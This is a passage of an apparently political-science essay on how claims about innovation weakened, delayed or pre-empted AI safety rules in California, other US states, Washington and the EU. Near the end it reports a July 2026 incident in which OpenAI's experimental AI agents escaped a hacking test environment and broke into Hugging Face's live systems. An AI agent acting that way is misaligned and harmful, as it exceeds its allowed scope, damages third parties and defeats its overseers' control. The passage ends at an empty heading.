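Wiener was right about the text, but his answer doesn't refute a weaker version of the objection. A developer that might share liability for what strangers do with its model has a reason to stop releasing models openly. Lofgren and Eshoo made this argument in their letter of 19 August, and it doesn't depend on misreading the shutdown clause. It is unknown whether many developers would have reacted that way.

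The claim that companies would leave the state was weaker. OpenAI (2024) quoted Lofgren's warning that they might incorporate elsewhere or decide not to release models in California. But the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state, wherever it was based, so a company could have avoided it only by leaving what Wiener called the world's fifth-largest economy. Wiener also overstated his case when he said such predictions had "consistently proven false". California's continued lead in technology shows there was no exodus, but some companies may still have left or never come.

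Lofgren and Eshoo also argued that a developer could release an open model in another state and Californians could still download it. This loophole was narrower than they implied, because the law would still have applied to any developer with customers in California, though not to a foreign laboratory with no business there.

In R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, trade associations and free-market groups claimed that developers would have to "guarantee that their models cannot be misused". By the time the legislature voted, the bill required developers to take reasonable care. A developer could have met that standard even if a criminal misused its model.

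Supporters said the bill would not affect start-ups. This was nearly true, since very few start-ups spend $100 million on training a model, but the threshold was based on the cost of the model, not the size of the company. Lofgren and Eshoo accepted that few companies would have to comply, but objected that only a handful of large firms would then deal with the regulators and could influence them. Requiring small firms to comply too would address that objection but greatly strengthen the one about burdens on start-ups.

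Opponents had a stronger case about the evidence. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), which several industry groups signed, called the harms "theoretical" because nobody had used such a model to cause mass casualties. This was accurate, though any law meant to prevent a first catastrophe will face that objection. The same letter called damage to California's innovation economy "all too real", although the bill was not yet law and had caused none. Both sides were making predictions, but the coalition demanded past examples only from the bill's supporters.

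OpenAI argued mainly that AI rules should be federal, citing national security and competition with China, and said that SB 1047 would slow innovation. Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He exaggerated slightly, because OpenAI did object to state agencies enforcing the protocols. But it did not say that any test or report would be too expensive, which someone would need to know to judge whether the bill would slow research.

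The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) likewise said that the bill would duplicate federal efforts. Wiener doubted that there would be much to duplicate. He wrote that, apart from the TikTok ban, Congress had passed no major technology law since the days of floppy disks. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Gandhi, whose organization Encode Justice was co-sponsoring the bill, found it surprising that members of a gridlocked Congress would try to obstruct a state. Even if an opponent sincerely wants Congress to regulate instead of the state, blocking the state bill leaves no rule in place if Congress does nothing.

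### Newsom's veto

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Google, Meta and OpenAI had opposed it, while Anthropic and Elon Musk had given it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Newsom's message gave only a small part of its space to innovation. As Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, explained his decision, he had three main objections:

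- The bill covered only the most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous.
- It ignored how people used a model, so a large system doing something basic would face the same strict standards as one making critical decisions.
- It did not rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do and how fast they are improving.

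Newsom devoted a single clause to the danger of "curtailing the very innovation" that serves the public, and ended by saying that the state should not needlessly thwart the technology's promise. He also rejected two of the opponents' favorite arguments, that there was no problem to solve and that California had no role in regulating AI's risks to national security. He wrote that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

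Newsom's objection to the size threshold is hard to reconcile with the earlier debate, in which Wiener had offered the threshold to address fears about start-ups. If smaller models are also dangerous, the remedy is a wider law, which would have burdened the companies that the threshold spared. Newsom later signed a law that again covered only the largest developers, so this objection probably did not lead to the veto by itself. He may have thought that a poorly targeted rule was tolerable when it required less of developers.

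Zvi, who supported the bill, wrote in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the veto message made the requirements sound heavier than they were. He summarized most of the bill as requiring companies to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. That describes the protocols fairly but leaves out the audits and the liability.

Newsom's stated reasons for the veto may not have been his real ones, since a governor with national ambitions might prefer to talk about evidence than about investors. His other decisions help test this. He signed 17 other AI bills that September, by California Compute's count, and Wiener had noted in August that some of the companies fighting SB 1047 also opposed some or all of the state's other AI bills. Industry opposition was therefore not always enough to get a veto. SB 1047 differed because it targeted the developers of the most advanced models and prominent Democrats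 opposed it. Lofgren praised the veto in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), citing the need for empirical data and federal action without mentioning innovation.

Newsom's veto defeated SB 1047 but did not keep it off the policy agenda. Before the final votes, the bill had already passed four policy committees, a fiscal committee and one full chamber. The legislature could have overridden the veto with two-thirds of each chamber. The bill had passed the Senate with 30 votes, more than the 27 required for an override, but its 48 votes in the Assembly were six short. SB 1047 is evidence that opponents weakened and then defeated a safety proposal, partly by arguing that it threatened innovation.

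### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act kept

After the veto, Newsom set up a working group to recommend how to regulate AI. One of the group's leaders, Fei-Fei Li, had argued against SB 1047. Wiener then wrote a new bill, SB 53, to match the group's findings, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Mapping AI Policy*, the two laws have largely similar requirements and are starting to act as a national standard for catastrophic risks.

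| | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability for a catastrophe | Yes, depending partly on the quality of the developer's protocol | No, only penalties for breaking the law's own rules | No, only penalties for breaking the law's own rules |
| Ability to shut down a model | Required | Dropped | Dropped |
| Outside audits | Required | Dropped | Dropped |
| Published safety plan | Required | Kept | Kept |
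| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Who must comply | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train | The largest frontier developers | The largest frontier developers |
| Support from AI companies | Anthropic, cautiously | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI, which also wanted a federal law |

KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* reported that Anthropic was the first large AI company to endorse SB 53, while large business and technology groups still opposed it. StateScoop's *Advocacy groups urge Newsom to sign California's AI bill* reported that several groups, including Tech Oversight California, wanted Newsom to sign it. Anthropic said that it had considered the lessons of SB 1047 and would still have preferred a federal law, but that AI would keep advancing before Washington reached consensus.

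In July 2024 Anthropic asked for SB 1047's deadline for reporting incidents to be extended from 72 hours to 15 days, arguing that a company in the middle of an emergency should not be distracted by paperwork. The committee refused, but the next year SB 53 gave developers 15 days. New York kept the shorter deadline and its bill was still signed, so the concession was evidently not always necessary to get a bill signed.

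These laws can be read as evidence that the innovation argument failed. Opponents also used it against SB 53, yet two of the biggest states passed safety laws within 15 months of the veto, and the largest developers now have legal duties they did not have in 2024. That makes it hard to claim that the argument keeps safety off the agenda.

The provisions that survived into later law are close to what SB 1047's opponents said in 2024 they could accept. Lofgren and Eshoo supported whistleblower protection and praised public reporting while attacking the rest of the bill. Anthropic had asked that enforcement before any harm occurred be mostly limited to making companies publish their plans and be honest about them. The provisions that disappeared were the ones most likely to cost a developer money or force it to change a product. The opposition, which included the innovation argument, seems to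 have narrowed what sponsors thought they could pass without stopping legislation altogether.

It is harder to say how large a part the innovation framing played. Sponsors may have concluded that nobody yet knew enough to write good audit rules, rather than just giving in. Later bills should help separate these explanations. If the obstacle was missing evidence, stricter duties should return as testing improves and incidents accumulate. Bills should stay close to disclosure regardless if sponsors were afraid of being called anti-innovation. In newer proposals, such as Illinois's SB 315, audits and liability are therefore better evidence of which explanation is right than another requirement to publish a plan.

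California's SB 813 reversed the logic of SB 1047. Wiener's earlier bill would have made developers more exposed to lawsuits if their safety work was poor, whereas SB 813 offered them legal protection for joining a voluntary scheme. The AI Now Institute, a critic of SB 813, says the March 2025 version would have let AI firms "self-certify" their models as safe and use the certificate to protect themselves from lawsuits, though the bill gave the job of certifying to private bodies approved by the state. Much would depend on how demanding those bodies were. They would compete for customers, and developers would have some reason to pick a lenient one.

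### Delay in California and Colorado

Opponents can also win a postponement, which attracts less attention than a veto. In 2024 Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan proposed AB 2930, which would have required developers and users of automated decision tools to assess and document the tools' effects. The bill did not become law, and in 2025 she introduced AB 1018 on the same subject. After industry opposition, she postponed the final vote until 2026.

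AB 1018 looks more like a non-decision than SB 1047 does. Someone had made a demand, opponents gained from the delay, and the Senate neither accepted nor rejected the bill in 2025. It is unclear whether the bill would have passed otherwise, which a non-decision also requires. A sponsor who expects to lose has good reason to wait, whether her colleagues fear for the technology industry or dislike the bill itself, so the delay alone doesn't show which reason applied. Delay also hurt the bill less than a defeat would have, since a pending bill can still be amended and taken up again.

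Colorado's AI Act of May 2024 required developers of high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. They also had to manage risks and assess the systems' effects. Governor Jared Polis signed the Act but said he was worried about its impact on the technology industry, and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect. Legislators delayed it until at least June 2026 and then revised it.

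The official who signed the law also made the innovation argument, so its influence on the delay is easier to believe than in most cases. But there was also a practical difficulty. The Institute for Law & AI notes that researchers have proposed at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of which conflict. If two groups of applicants repay loans at different rates, a system that approves the same share of each group will usually make more mistakes about one group than the other. A company can't satisfy both standards, equal approval rates and equal error rates, and a legislature might reasonably want more time to say which one it means.

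Delaying or vetoing a law also prevents anyone from testing the prediction that it will harm innovation, because nobody can measure the law's effects until it is in force. Opponents can repeat the prediction before the next deadline without new evidence.

### Party lines in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado

The laws discussed so far came from states where Democrats held power. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) examines when AI regulation divides legislators by party. It uses a survey of state legislators from late 2021 and early 2022, and a study of four laws that Idaho, Illinois and Colorado passed between 2019 and 2022.

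The survey drew responses from 129 legislators in 44 states, about 2% of those invited, and none were from California. Of the respondents, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait. Asked to choose between two views, 73% said AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern that innovators should take more seriously, rather than that its benefits were tremendous and its risks easy to handle. Democrats (76%) and Republicans (70%) differed little on this question.

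The parties disagreed more about methods than about risk. 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans favored formal government regulation. Republicans were also somewhat more likely to say that regulation would "stifle innovation", though chance could explain that gap (p = 0.09). The sample included only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so the 29-point difference over formal regulation has a margin of error of about ±17 points. The difference is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Because the sample is so small, the parties could also differ by 20 points on risk, even though their answers were similar.

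The Illinois laws show how opposition can appear when a rule becomes more specific. In 2019 the legislature required employers to notify applicants and get their consent before using AI to judge video interviews. The bill passed with support from both parties. Two years later, an amendment called for some of these employers to report the race and ethnicity of applicants and hires. A Republican supporter stressed that it involved no fee or certificate, and it had no means of enforcement. Some opponents still called it an unacceptable burden on small businesses, and a small group of Republicans voted against it. This suggests that people sometimes call even inexpensive rules a burden. But the amendment also raised the subject of racial bias, so the parties may not have divided over cost.

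In Colorado, who had to bear the burden of a technology rule, and how well they were organized, seems to have mattered more than how strict the rule sounded. In 2021 the state required insurers to test their pricing systems for discrimination and report the results. Ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce had opposed the bill or demanded large changes, and the vote followed party lines. In 2022 the state temporarily barred its police and public schools from acquiring facial recognition. This sounds much stricter, but it left private companies free to use their products, and some Republicans voted for it. Only two witnesses opposed that bill, one of them from Clearview AI, a young company that sells the technology, while six academics supported it.

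That finding may not carry over to SB 1047. Jacobson and her colleagues describe AI developers in those years as isolated and inexperienced in lobbying, but by 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta were all making their own case in Sacramento. The study also covers only bills that became law, so it can't show how often an argument about innovation stopped a bill.

Idaho's case matters most for interpreting SB 53. In 2019 a Republican legislator proposed requiring that any software used to decide which defendants stay in jail before trial be free of bias, and that the public be allowed to inspect how it works. Opponents doubted that the bias existed, and nobody could say how a developer would prove its absence. The sponsor dropped the bias requirement but kept the right to inspect, with no exception for trade secrets. The legislature passed the bill unanimously. The bail industry, which stood to lose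 business if judges relied on the software, had helped draft the bill.

Idaho thus ended up requiring disclosure but setting no standard for the software to meet, much as California did six years later. Fear of losing an industry had little to do with Idaho's decision. Disclosure may be what legislators can agree on when they don't know how to test a technology. In that case, SB 53 might have looked similar even if nobody had called SB 1047 a threat to innovation.

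## Rules withdrawn, postponed or pre-empted in Washington and Brussels

California and New York reduced their AI safety laws to little more than disclosure requirements, and in December 2025 the federal government began to challenge even those. By then, officials in Washington and Brussels had spent most of a year removing or delaying measures that were already in force or well on their way to taking effect. They usually cited innovation as a reason, but rarely as the only one.

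### Biden's order and its replacement

President Biden's October 2023 order required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training runs and share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and signed a replacement three days later. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025) claimed that Biden's requirements "would stifle private sector innovation and threaten American technological leadership".

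Trump might have revoked Biden's AI order even if no one had framed it as a threat to innovation. It was the 59th entry, item (ggg), in a list of revocations recorded in the U.S. Code. He was cancelling his predecessor's orders wholesale, including ones that had nothing to do with AI. But he had promised to repeal this one in particular. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the administration also complained that Biden's policy reflected ideological bias.

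Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) point out in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* that Biden's order had also promised to promote "responsible innovation" so that America could lead in AI. Biden and Trump shared that goal but disagreed about whether reporting duties hindered it.

*Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump's replacement for Biden's order, as published in the Federal Register, required officials to review everything agencies had done under the earlier order. They were to suspend, revise or rescind whatever might be an obstacle to America's "global AI dominance". If an agency couldn't do this at once, it had to offer every available exemption in the meantime, so companies could escape a rule before the agency repealed it. Trump listed national security among the purposes of dominance, which left officials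 one respectable argument for keeping a safety test.

### What the AI Action Plan kept

The administration published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, after receiving the company letters described earlier. CNAS's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) reprints much of it with comments by staff of CNAS, a Washington think tank that works on security. The deregulatory part included these steps:

- find and repeal federal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI
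- consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" before giving it AI-related money
- review the Federal Trade Commission's past investigations and orders, and try to undo any that "unduly burden AI innovation"

But the plan also contained a good deal of safety work. The government would test whether the most advanced models could help with cyberattacks or with making biological or chemical weapons. It would fund research on controlling AI systems and understanding why they produce their outputs, and prepare for AI accidents. Laboratories with federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their customers, and the plan called for enforcement instead of "voluntary attestation".

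That is a mandatory safety rule, but it applies to biologists. The administration dropped duties on AI developers and kept safety work that the government would do itself or require of others. A belief that American AI companies must not be slowed would explain this pattern, but a general dislike of safety would not.

Janet Egan of CNAS welcomed the plans for accidents, arguing that a large AI incident could "undermine public trust, stall innovation and undermine U.S. AI leadership", as accidents had done to nuclear energy. In this counter-frame, even someone who cares only about innovation should want some safety rules.

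### The ten-year ban on state AI laws

Republicans in Congress had meanwhile tried to block state AI laws. In May 2025 the House put a ten-year ban on enforcing them into Trump's tax and budget bill, which it passed by 215 votes to 214. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene said afterwards that she had voted for the bill without knowing the ban was in it.

Senate rules restrict a budget bill to matters that affect federal money, so Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, tied the ban to broadband grants. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* describes the text of 5 June as covering $500 million in new grants. However, Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that the wording of 25 June threatened all $42 billion of the broadband program, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation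 Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. If she was right, a state that kept enforcing its AI laws risked losing far more than the new grants.

The ban was the top priority of Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). Two White House advisers, David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, also supported it. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general opposed it, as did Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. According to Inside Privacy, she argued that it would undermine state laws on privacy and children's safety online.

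Blackburn and Cruz then agreed on a five-year ban with exceptions for children's online safety and for people's images and likenesses. Andrews reports that this version was gaining support until Blackburn backed out. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

The margin makes the opposition look stronger than it was. Even Cruz voted for removal once he had lost, and the five-year version might have passed if Blackburn had kept to the deal. The result was still a heavy defeat for people who had argued, with the backing of the White House and the industry's largest companies, that state laws threatened American AI.

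But it was not a victory for rules on catastrophic risk. Republican senators objected, according to Axios (2025), because their own states had AI laws they valued and because popular internet grants were at stake. Cantwell talked about robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars, and promised a federal framework that would speed up American leadership in AI. A senator could have agreed with all of this and still opposed mandatory testing of advanced models.

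The ban passed the House but failed badly in the Senate. Culpepper's work on quiet politics suggests that public attention made the difference, since few people had noticed the ban in May and hundreds of organizations and officials were campaigning against it by late June. The voting rules also differed, because House members had to accept or reject the entire budget bill, while senators could vote on the ban by itself. Public attention and the voting rules probably both contributed, but the votes don't show how much each mattered.

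### Why pre-emption matters to non-decisions

Dahl was confident that a dissatisfied group could get a hearing somewhere in American politics because it had many places to try, but pre-emption removes those places.

Suppose that each of the 50 states has a 4% chance of passing a strict testing law in a given year, and Congress has a 10% chance. If the states decide independently, the chance that at least one of them acts is

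1 − 0.96⁵⁰ ≈ 0.87

Barring the states from acting lowers the chance that anyone acts from at least 87% to 10%. The true figure for the states could be lower because they copy one another. But one large state may be enough, because a developer that wants customers there has to obey its law.

Supporters of pre-emption object that people in the other 49 states don't elect California's legislators, yet those legislators may shape the products everyone uses. A federal law that overrides the states and sets its own standard gives the decision to representatives of the whole country. This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to the 2025 ban, which contained no federal safety standard. The ban would have left only Congress able to regulate, and Congress had not passed a safety standard and had no deadline for passing one.

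The ban would have been an open decision, made by a vote in Congress, and also a barrier to anyone who later wanted a state testing law.

### The December 2025 order against state laws

In the Action Plan, the administration had promised not to interfere with states that passed "prudent laws". Less than five months later, Trump signed the order printed in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He wrote that American AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation", and gave several instructions:

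- The Attorney General would set up a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws.
- The Commerce Department would list "onerous" state laws within 90 days, and states on the list would lose some of their remaining broadband money, as far as federal law allowed.
- Agencies would consider giving other grants only to states that passed no such law or promised not to enforce the ones they had.
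- The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national reporting standard that overrode conflicting state rules.
- White House advisers would draft a bill for Congress to pre-empt the states.

A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so most of the order's effect depended on courts, agencies or Congress. It did not stop every state from enacting AI laws, as New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later the same month.

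Trump argued that 50 sets of state rules hinder innovation because they are hard to follow, particularly for start-ups. This argument has some force against state AI laws in general, of which Reason counted nearly 100, but much less against the laws on catastrophic risk, because California's and New York's are similar and apply only to the largest developers. Trump also complained that some states were forcing ideological bias into models and regulating beyond their borders, but these complaints are not about innovation.

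The advisers' bill had to exempt most state rules on data centers, states' own use of AI, and state laws on child safety, the issue over which Blackburn had fought the moratorium. Trump named no exception for catastrophic risk, though he left room for further topics. He also told the Commerce Department to look for laws that might violate the Constitution by forcing developers to disclose or report information. A successful challenge to such laws could remove the disclosure duties that the states had managed to agree on.

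The condition on grants is the part most likely to produce non-decisions. Courts can review lawsuits and researchers can count them, but a legislator who quietly drops a testing bill to protect her state's grants leaves no court case or vote to examine.

### Vance in Paris

By the time Congress debated the ban, the administration had already made its argument abroad. The first global AI summit, in Britain in 2023, had "safety" in its title, but France called the one it hosted in February 2025 the AI Action Summit. GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025) reports that Vice President JD Vance told the audience he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" instead of AI safety. Vance also said that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" (*JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*).

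JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation" would kill the industry just as it was taking off, and objected to foreign governments "tightening the screws" on technology companies, according to Madhani and Adamson (2025) in *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit*. His critics seldom quote his qualification that not all concerns about safety "go out the window", which Hodges (2025), who admired the speech, reports in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*.

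Sixty-one countries and regional blocs signed the summit's declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain refused. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* stresses that their reasons were very different. The British government complained that the declaration was unclear about global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Taken at face value, Britain wanted more about danger in the text. But Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with (BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*).

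The French had set the summit's agenda before Vance arrived, so he cannot have pushed safety off it. They wanted investment, and announced commitments of more than €109 billion. Vance's speech is better evidence that the American government had adopted the innovation argument and would use it against other countries' rules.

### Safety becomes security

Three days after Vance spoke, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, technology secretary Peter Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change". It would study how people could use AI for weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, but not bias or freedom of speech.

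The government presented this as a way to increase public confidence in AI and therefore economic growth. According to UKAuthority, Birtwistle saw a shift from safety toward national security and worried about what the institute would now leave out. But Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, told Parliament that the team had always had these priorities. He also cited a warning that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them, and said Britain must not ignore it. The risk of losing control over AI stayed within the institute's remit, at least formally.

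The American change went further. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). The claim was odd, since the institute had relied on voluntary agreements and lacked the power to limit anyone.

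CAISI would keep testing models, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The word "demonstrable" could matter a lot, because a laboratory can show that a model helps people write malicious software, but it is much harder to show in advance that a future model will escape human control. CAISI was also told to help protect American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, a task that has little to do with testing.

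Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission (MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Paulo Carvao (2025) of the Harvard Kennedy School saw it as a shift from long-term risk toward speed and competitiveness. Both may be right, because the staff can run the same tests even if the government wants them for a different purpose.

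Presenting safety as security seems to have preserved the institutes' testing. Few politicians will call it anti-innovation to check whether a chatbot can help a terrorist. Caleb Withers of CNAS notes that it was initially unclear whether the American institute would survive. Britain's institute kept doing most of its previous work under its new name. In the United States, the renaming narrowed the institute's stated remit, though the Action Plan restored part of it a month later by backing research on AI control.

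The plan justified that research partly on the grounds that the military can't rely on systems it can't predict. That is a good reason to make a model dependable enough to use, but a much weaker reason for a rule that would keep a dangerous model off the market.

### The AI Liability Directive

On 11 February 2025, the day of Vance's speech, the European Commission announced that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive. The announcement was part of the Commission's annual work programme, which officials had prepared beforehand, so the speech did not cause it.

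The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people sue over harm from AI. It would have let courts order companies to hand over evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had led to the harm unless the company showed otherwise. The Commission said it withdrew the proposal because it foresaw no agreement on it. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament in charge of the directive, disagreed and wanted to continue.

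There was also a legal reason to drop the proposal, because in 2024 the EU had extended its product liability law to software, including AI, and that law overlapped with part of the proposal. The AI Now Institute instead points to political causes: gains by the right in European elections, a growing tendency to treat AI as a security matter, and pressure from Trump. Any of these could have made the Commission less willing to fight for a proposal that was already stalled. The Commission did not mention innovation in its official reason, but its work programme as a whole was about simpler rules and competitiveness.

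### The Digital Omnibus

The EU's AI Act was already law when the Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay part of it, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the main duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses such as hiring, credit and education | August 2026 | December 2027 | 16 months |
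| AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 | 12 months |

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) reports that Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, warned that the proposal would "let loose unsafe AI systems in the EU". The Commission said that companies could not yet comply sensibly because the technical standards were late. A company that follows these standards can presume that it meets the law. European standards bodies had missed their April 2025 deadline for delivering them, so a supporter of the Act could favor a delay for this reason alone.

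The timing suggests that the late standards were not the only reason the Commission had changed its mind about a pause by November 2025. In early July, executives of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause, and the Commission publicly refused, even though the standards were already late. In August, Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American companies. In September, Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, called for a pause in the high-risk rules. His influential 2024 report for the Commission had blamed heavy regulation for some of Europe's weakness in technology.

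American pressure explains less than it appears to. The high-risk duties fall on many European manufacturers, banks and employers, while the Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, fall most heavily on American developers. The general-purpose rules remained in place, though the Commission would probably have started with them if it had mainly been trying to please Washington. The AI Now Institute notes that digital rules give Europe leverage in a trade dispute, which is a reason to keep them, and that European officials would be embarrassed to bend to American pressure. Their denials of such pressure are therefore weak evidence.

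Draghi's argument fits the choice of rules better, because he worried about European companies and the Omnibus gave them relief. Here Europeans were making the innovation argument about their own economy, and that argument and the late standards together probably account for most of the delay. If the standards are ready in 2027 and the EU still postpones the duties again, that would suggest the innovation argument mattered more than the late standards.

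The rules the EU kept matter more for preventing severe harm from AI than the ones it postponed. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from them, evaluate their models and fine them up to 3% of their worldwide revenue. The Omnibus also added a ban on AI tools for making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

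### Which of these were non-decisions

The table applies the test set out earlier. It leaves out the condition that someone gained, because someone did in every case.

| Case | Demand | Barrier before a decision | Would have advanced otherwise | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order | Yes, already in force | None | Would have stayed in force | Open reversal |
| Ten-year ban on state laws | Yes, in many states | The ban, which failed | Does not arise | Failed attempt to create a barrier |
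| December 2025 order | Yes, in many states | Threat of lawsuits and lost grants | Unknown, though New York acted anyway | Possible non-decisions, unproven |
| Safety at the Paris summit | Yes | The hosts' choice of agenda | Doubtful | Unproven |
| Renamed institutes | Yes, for testing | None for security risks | Testing continued | Narrower remit in America, no non-decision shown |
| AI Liability Directive | Yes | Withdrawal before a final vote | Doubtful, given the deadlock | Closest to a non-decision, unproven |
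| EU high-risk duties | Yes, already law | None | Would have applied from August 2026 | Open postponement |

The directive comes closest because the Commission, acting as gatekeeper, ended it before Parliament and the member states could vote. Only the Commission can withdraw its own proposal, so Voss could not save it. But the directive does not meet the last condition if the member states would have blocked it anyway. If a majority was within reach, the Commission's claim of deadlock was an excuse. Records of what each government said in the negotiations would help settle whether it was.

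Assessing the December order's effect requires a different kind of evidence, because any bills it stopped may never have been written. Some states depend much more than others on the grants that the order put at risk. If the threat works, the more dependent states should introduce fewer AI safety bills after December 2025 than their earlier record would suggest, while states that depend little on the grants should introduce about as many as before.

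## Congress before and after the AI agent attacks of July 2026

Officials in Washington and Brussels withdrew or delayed safety rules while warnings about AI escaping human control were still mostly predictions. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well experimental models could break into computer systems. Its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, got out of the test environment and into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July and called it "unprecedented", according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*. The breach was a focusing event in Kingdon's sense. If the innovation argument had been keeping safety proposals off the federal agenda, Congress should have treated those proposals differently afterwards.

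### The bills

| Proposal | Sponsors | First public | Main content | Furthest known step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | September 2025 | Mandatory testing by the Energy Department | Sent to a Senate committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Draft in June 2026, bill on 23 July | Public safety frameworks, outside audits, power to suspend development that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Sent to two House committees |
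| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | 23 July 2026 | Developers must be able to shut systems down, and the government can order it | Sent to a House committee |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's draft | Two Republicans and a Democrat | Reported in September 2026 | Duty of care, power to block unsafe models, limits on state laws | Negotiation |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Announced on 3 September 2026 | Permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause | Introduced on 23 and 24 September and sent to a committee in each chamber, according to The Standard |
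| AI Emergency Button Act | Kennedy (R) | On the Senate floor in September 2026 | A shutdown switch that companies control | One senator blocked a request for fast passage |

Senators had proposed strict rules well before the attacks. According to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would fine companies at least $1 million a day for refusing to comply with federal testing. The bill's last recorded step is its referral to the Commerce Committee on the day they introduced it. An earlier bill on AI innovation and accountability, which Thune and Klobuchar first introduced in 2023, got through committee in the previous Congress. None of the bills in the table is known to have got through a committee.

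Dates of introduction alone overstate the attack's influence on Congress. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure, but they had published much of the plan seven weeks earlier, in a discussion draft announced on 4 June (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). A safety group had already complained that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported.

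Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day. Two days is very little time to write a bill, so they may have had most of it ready, as Kingdon would expect. The bill fits the incident surprisingly badly. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face breach began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. The attack may have drawn attention to the bill without shaping its text.

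The attack's influence on the content of legislation is clearest in a smaller proposal, the Stop Rogue AI Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced in September. It would have the federal standards institute develop ways to track AI agents and check who built them. WLRN reports that the two representatives cited Hugging Face as an example of the problem.

### How opponents answered

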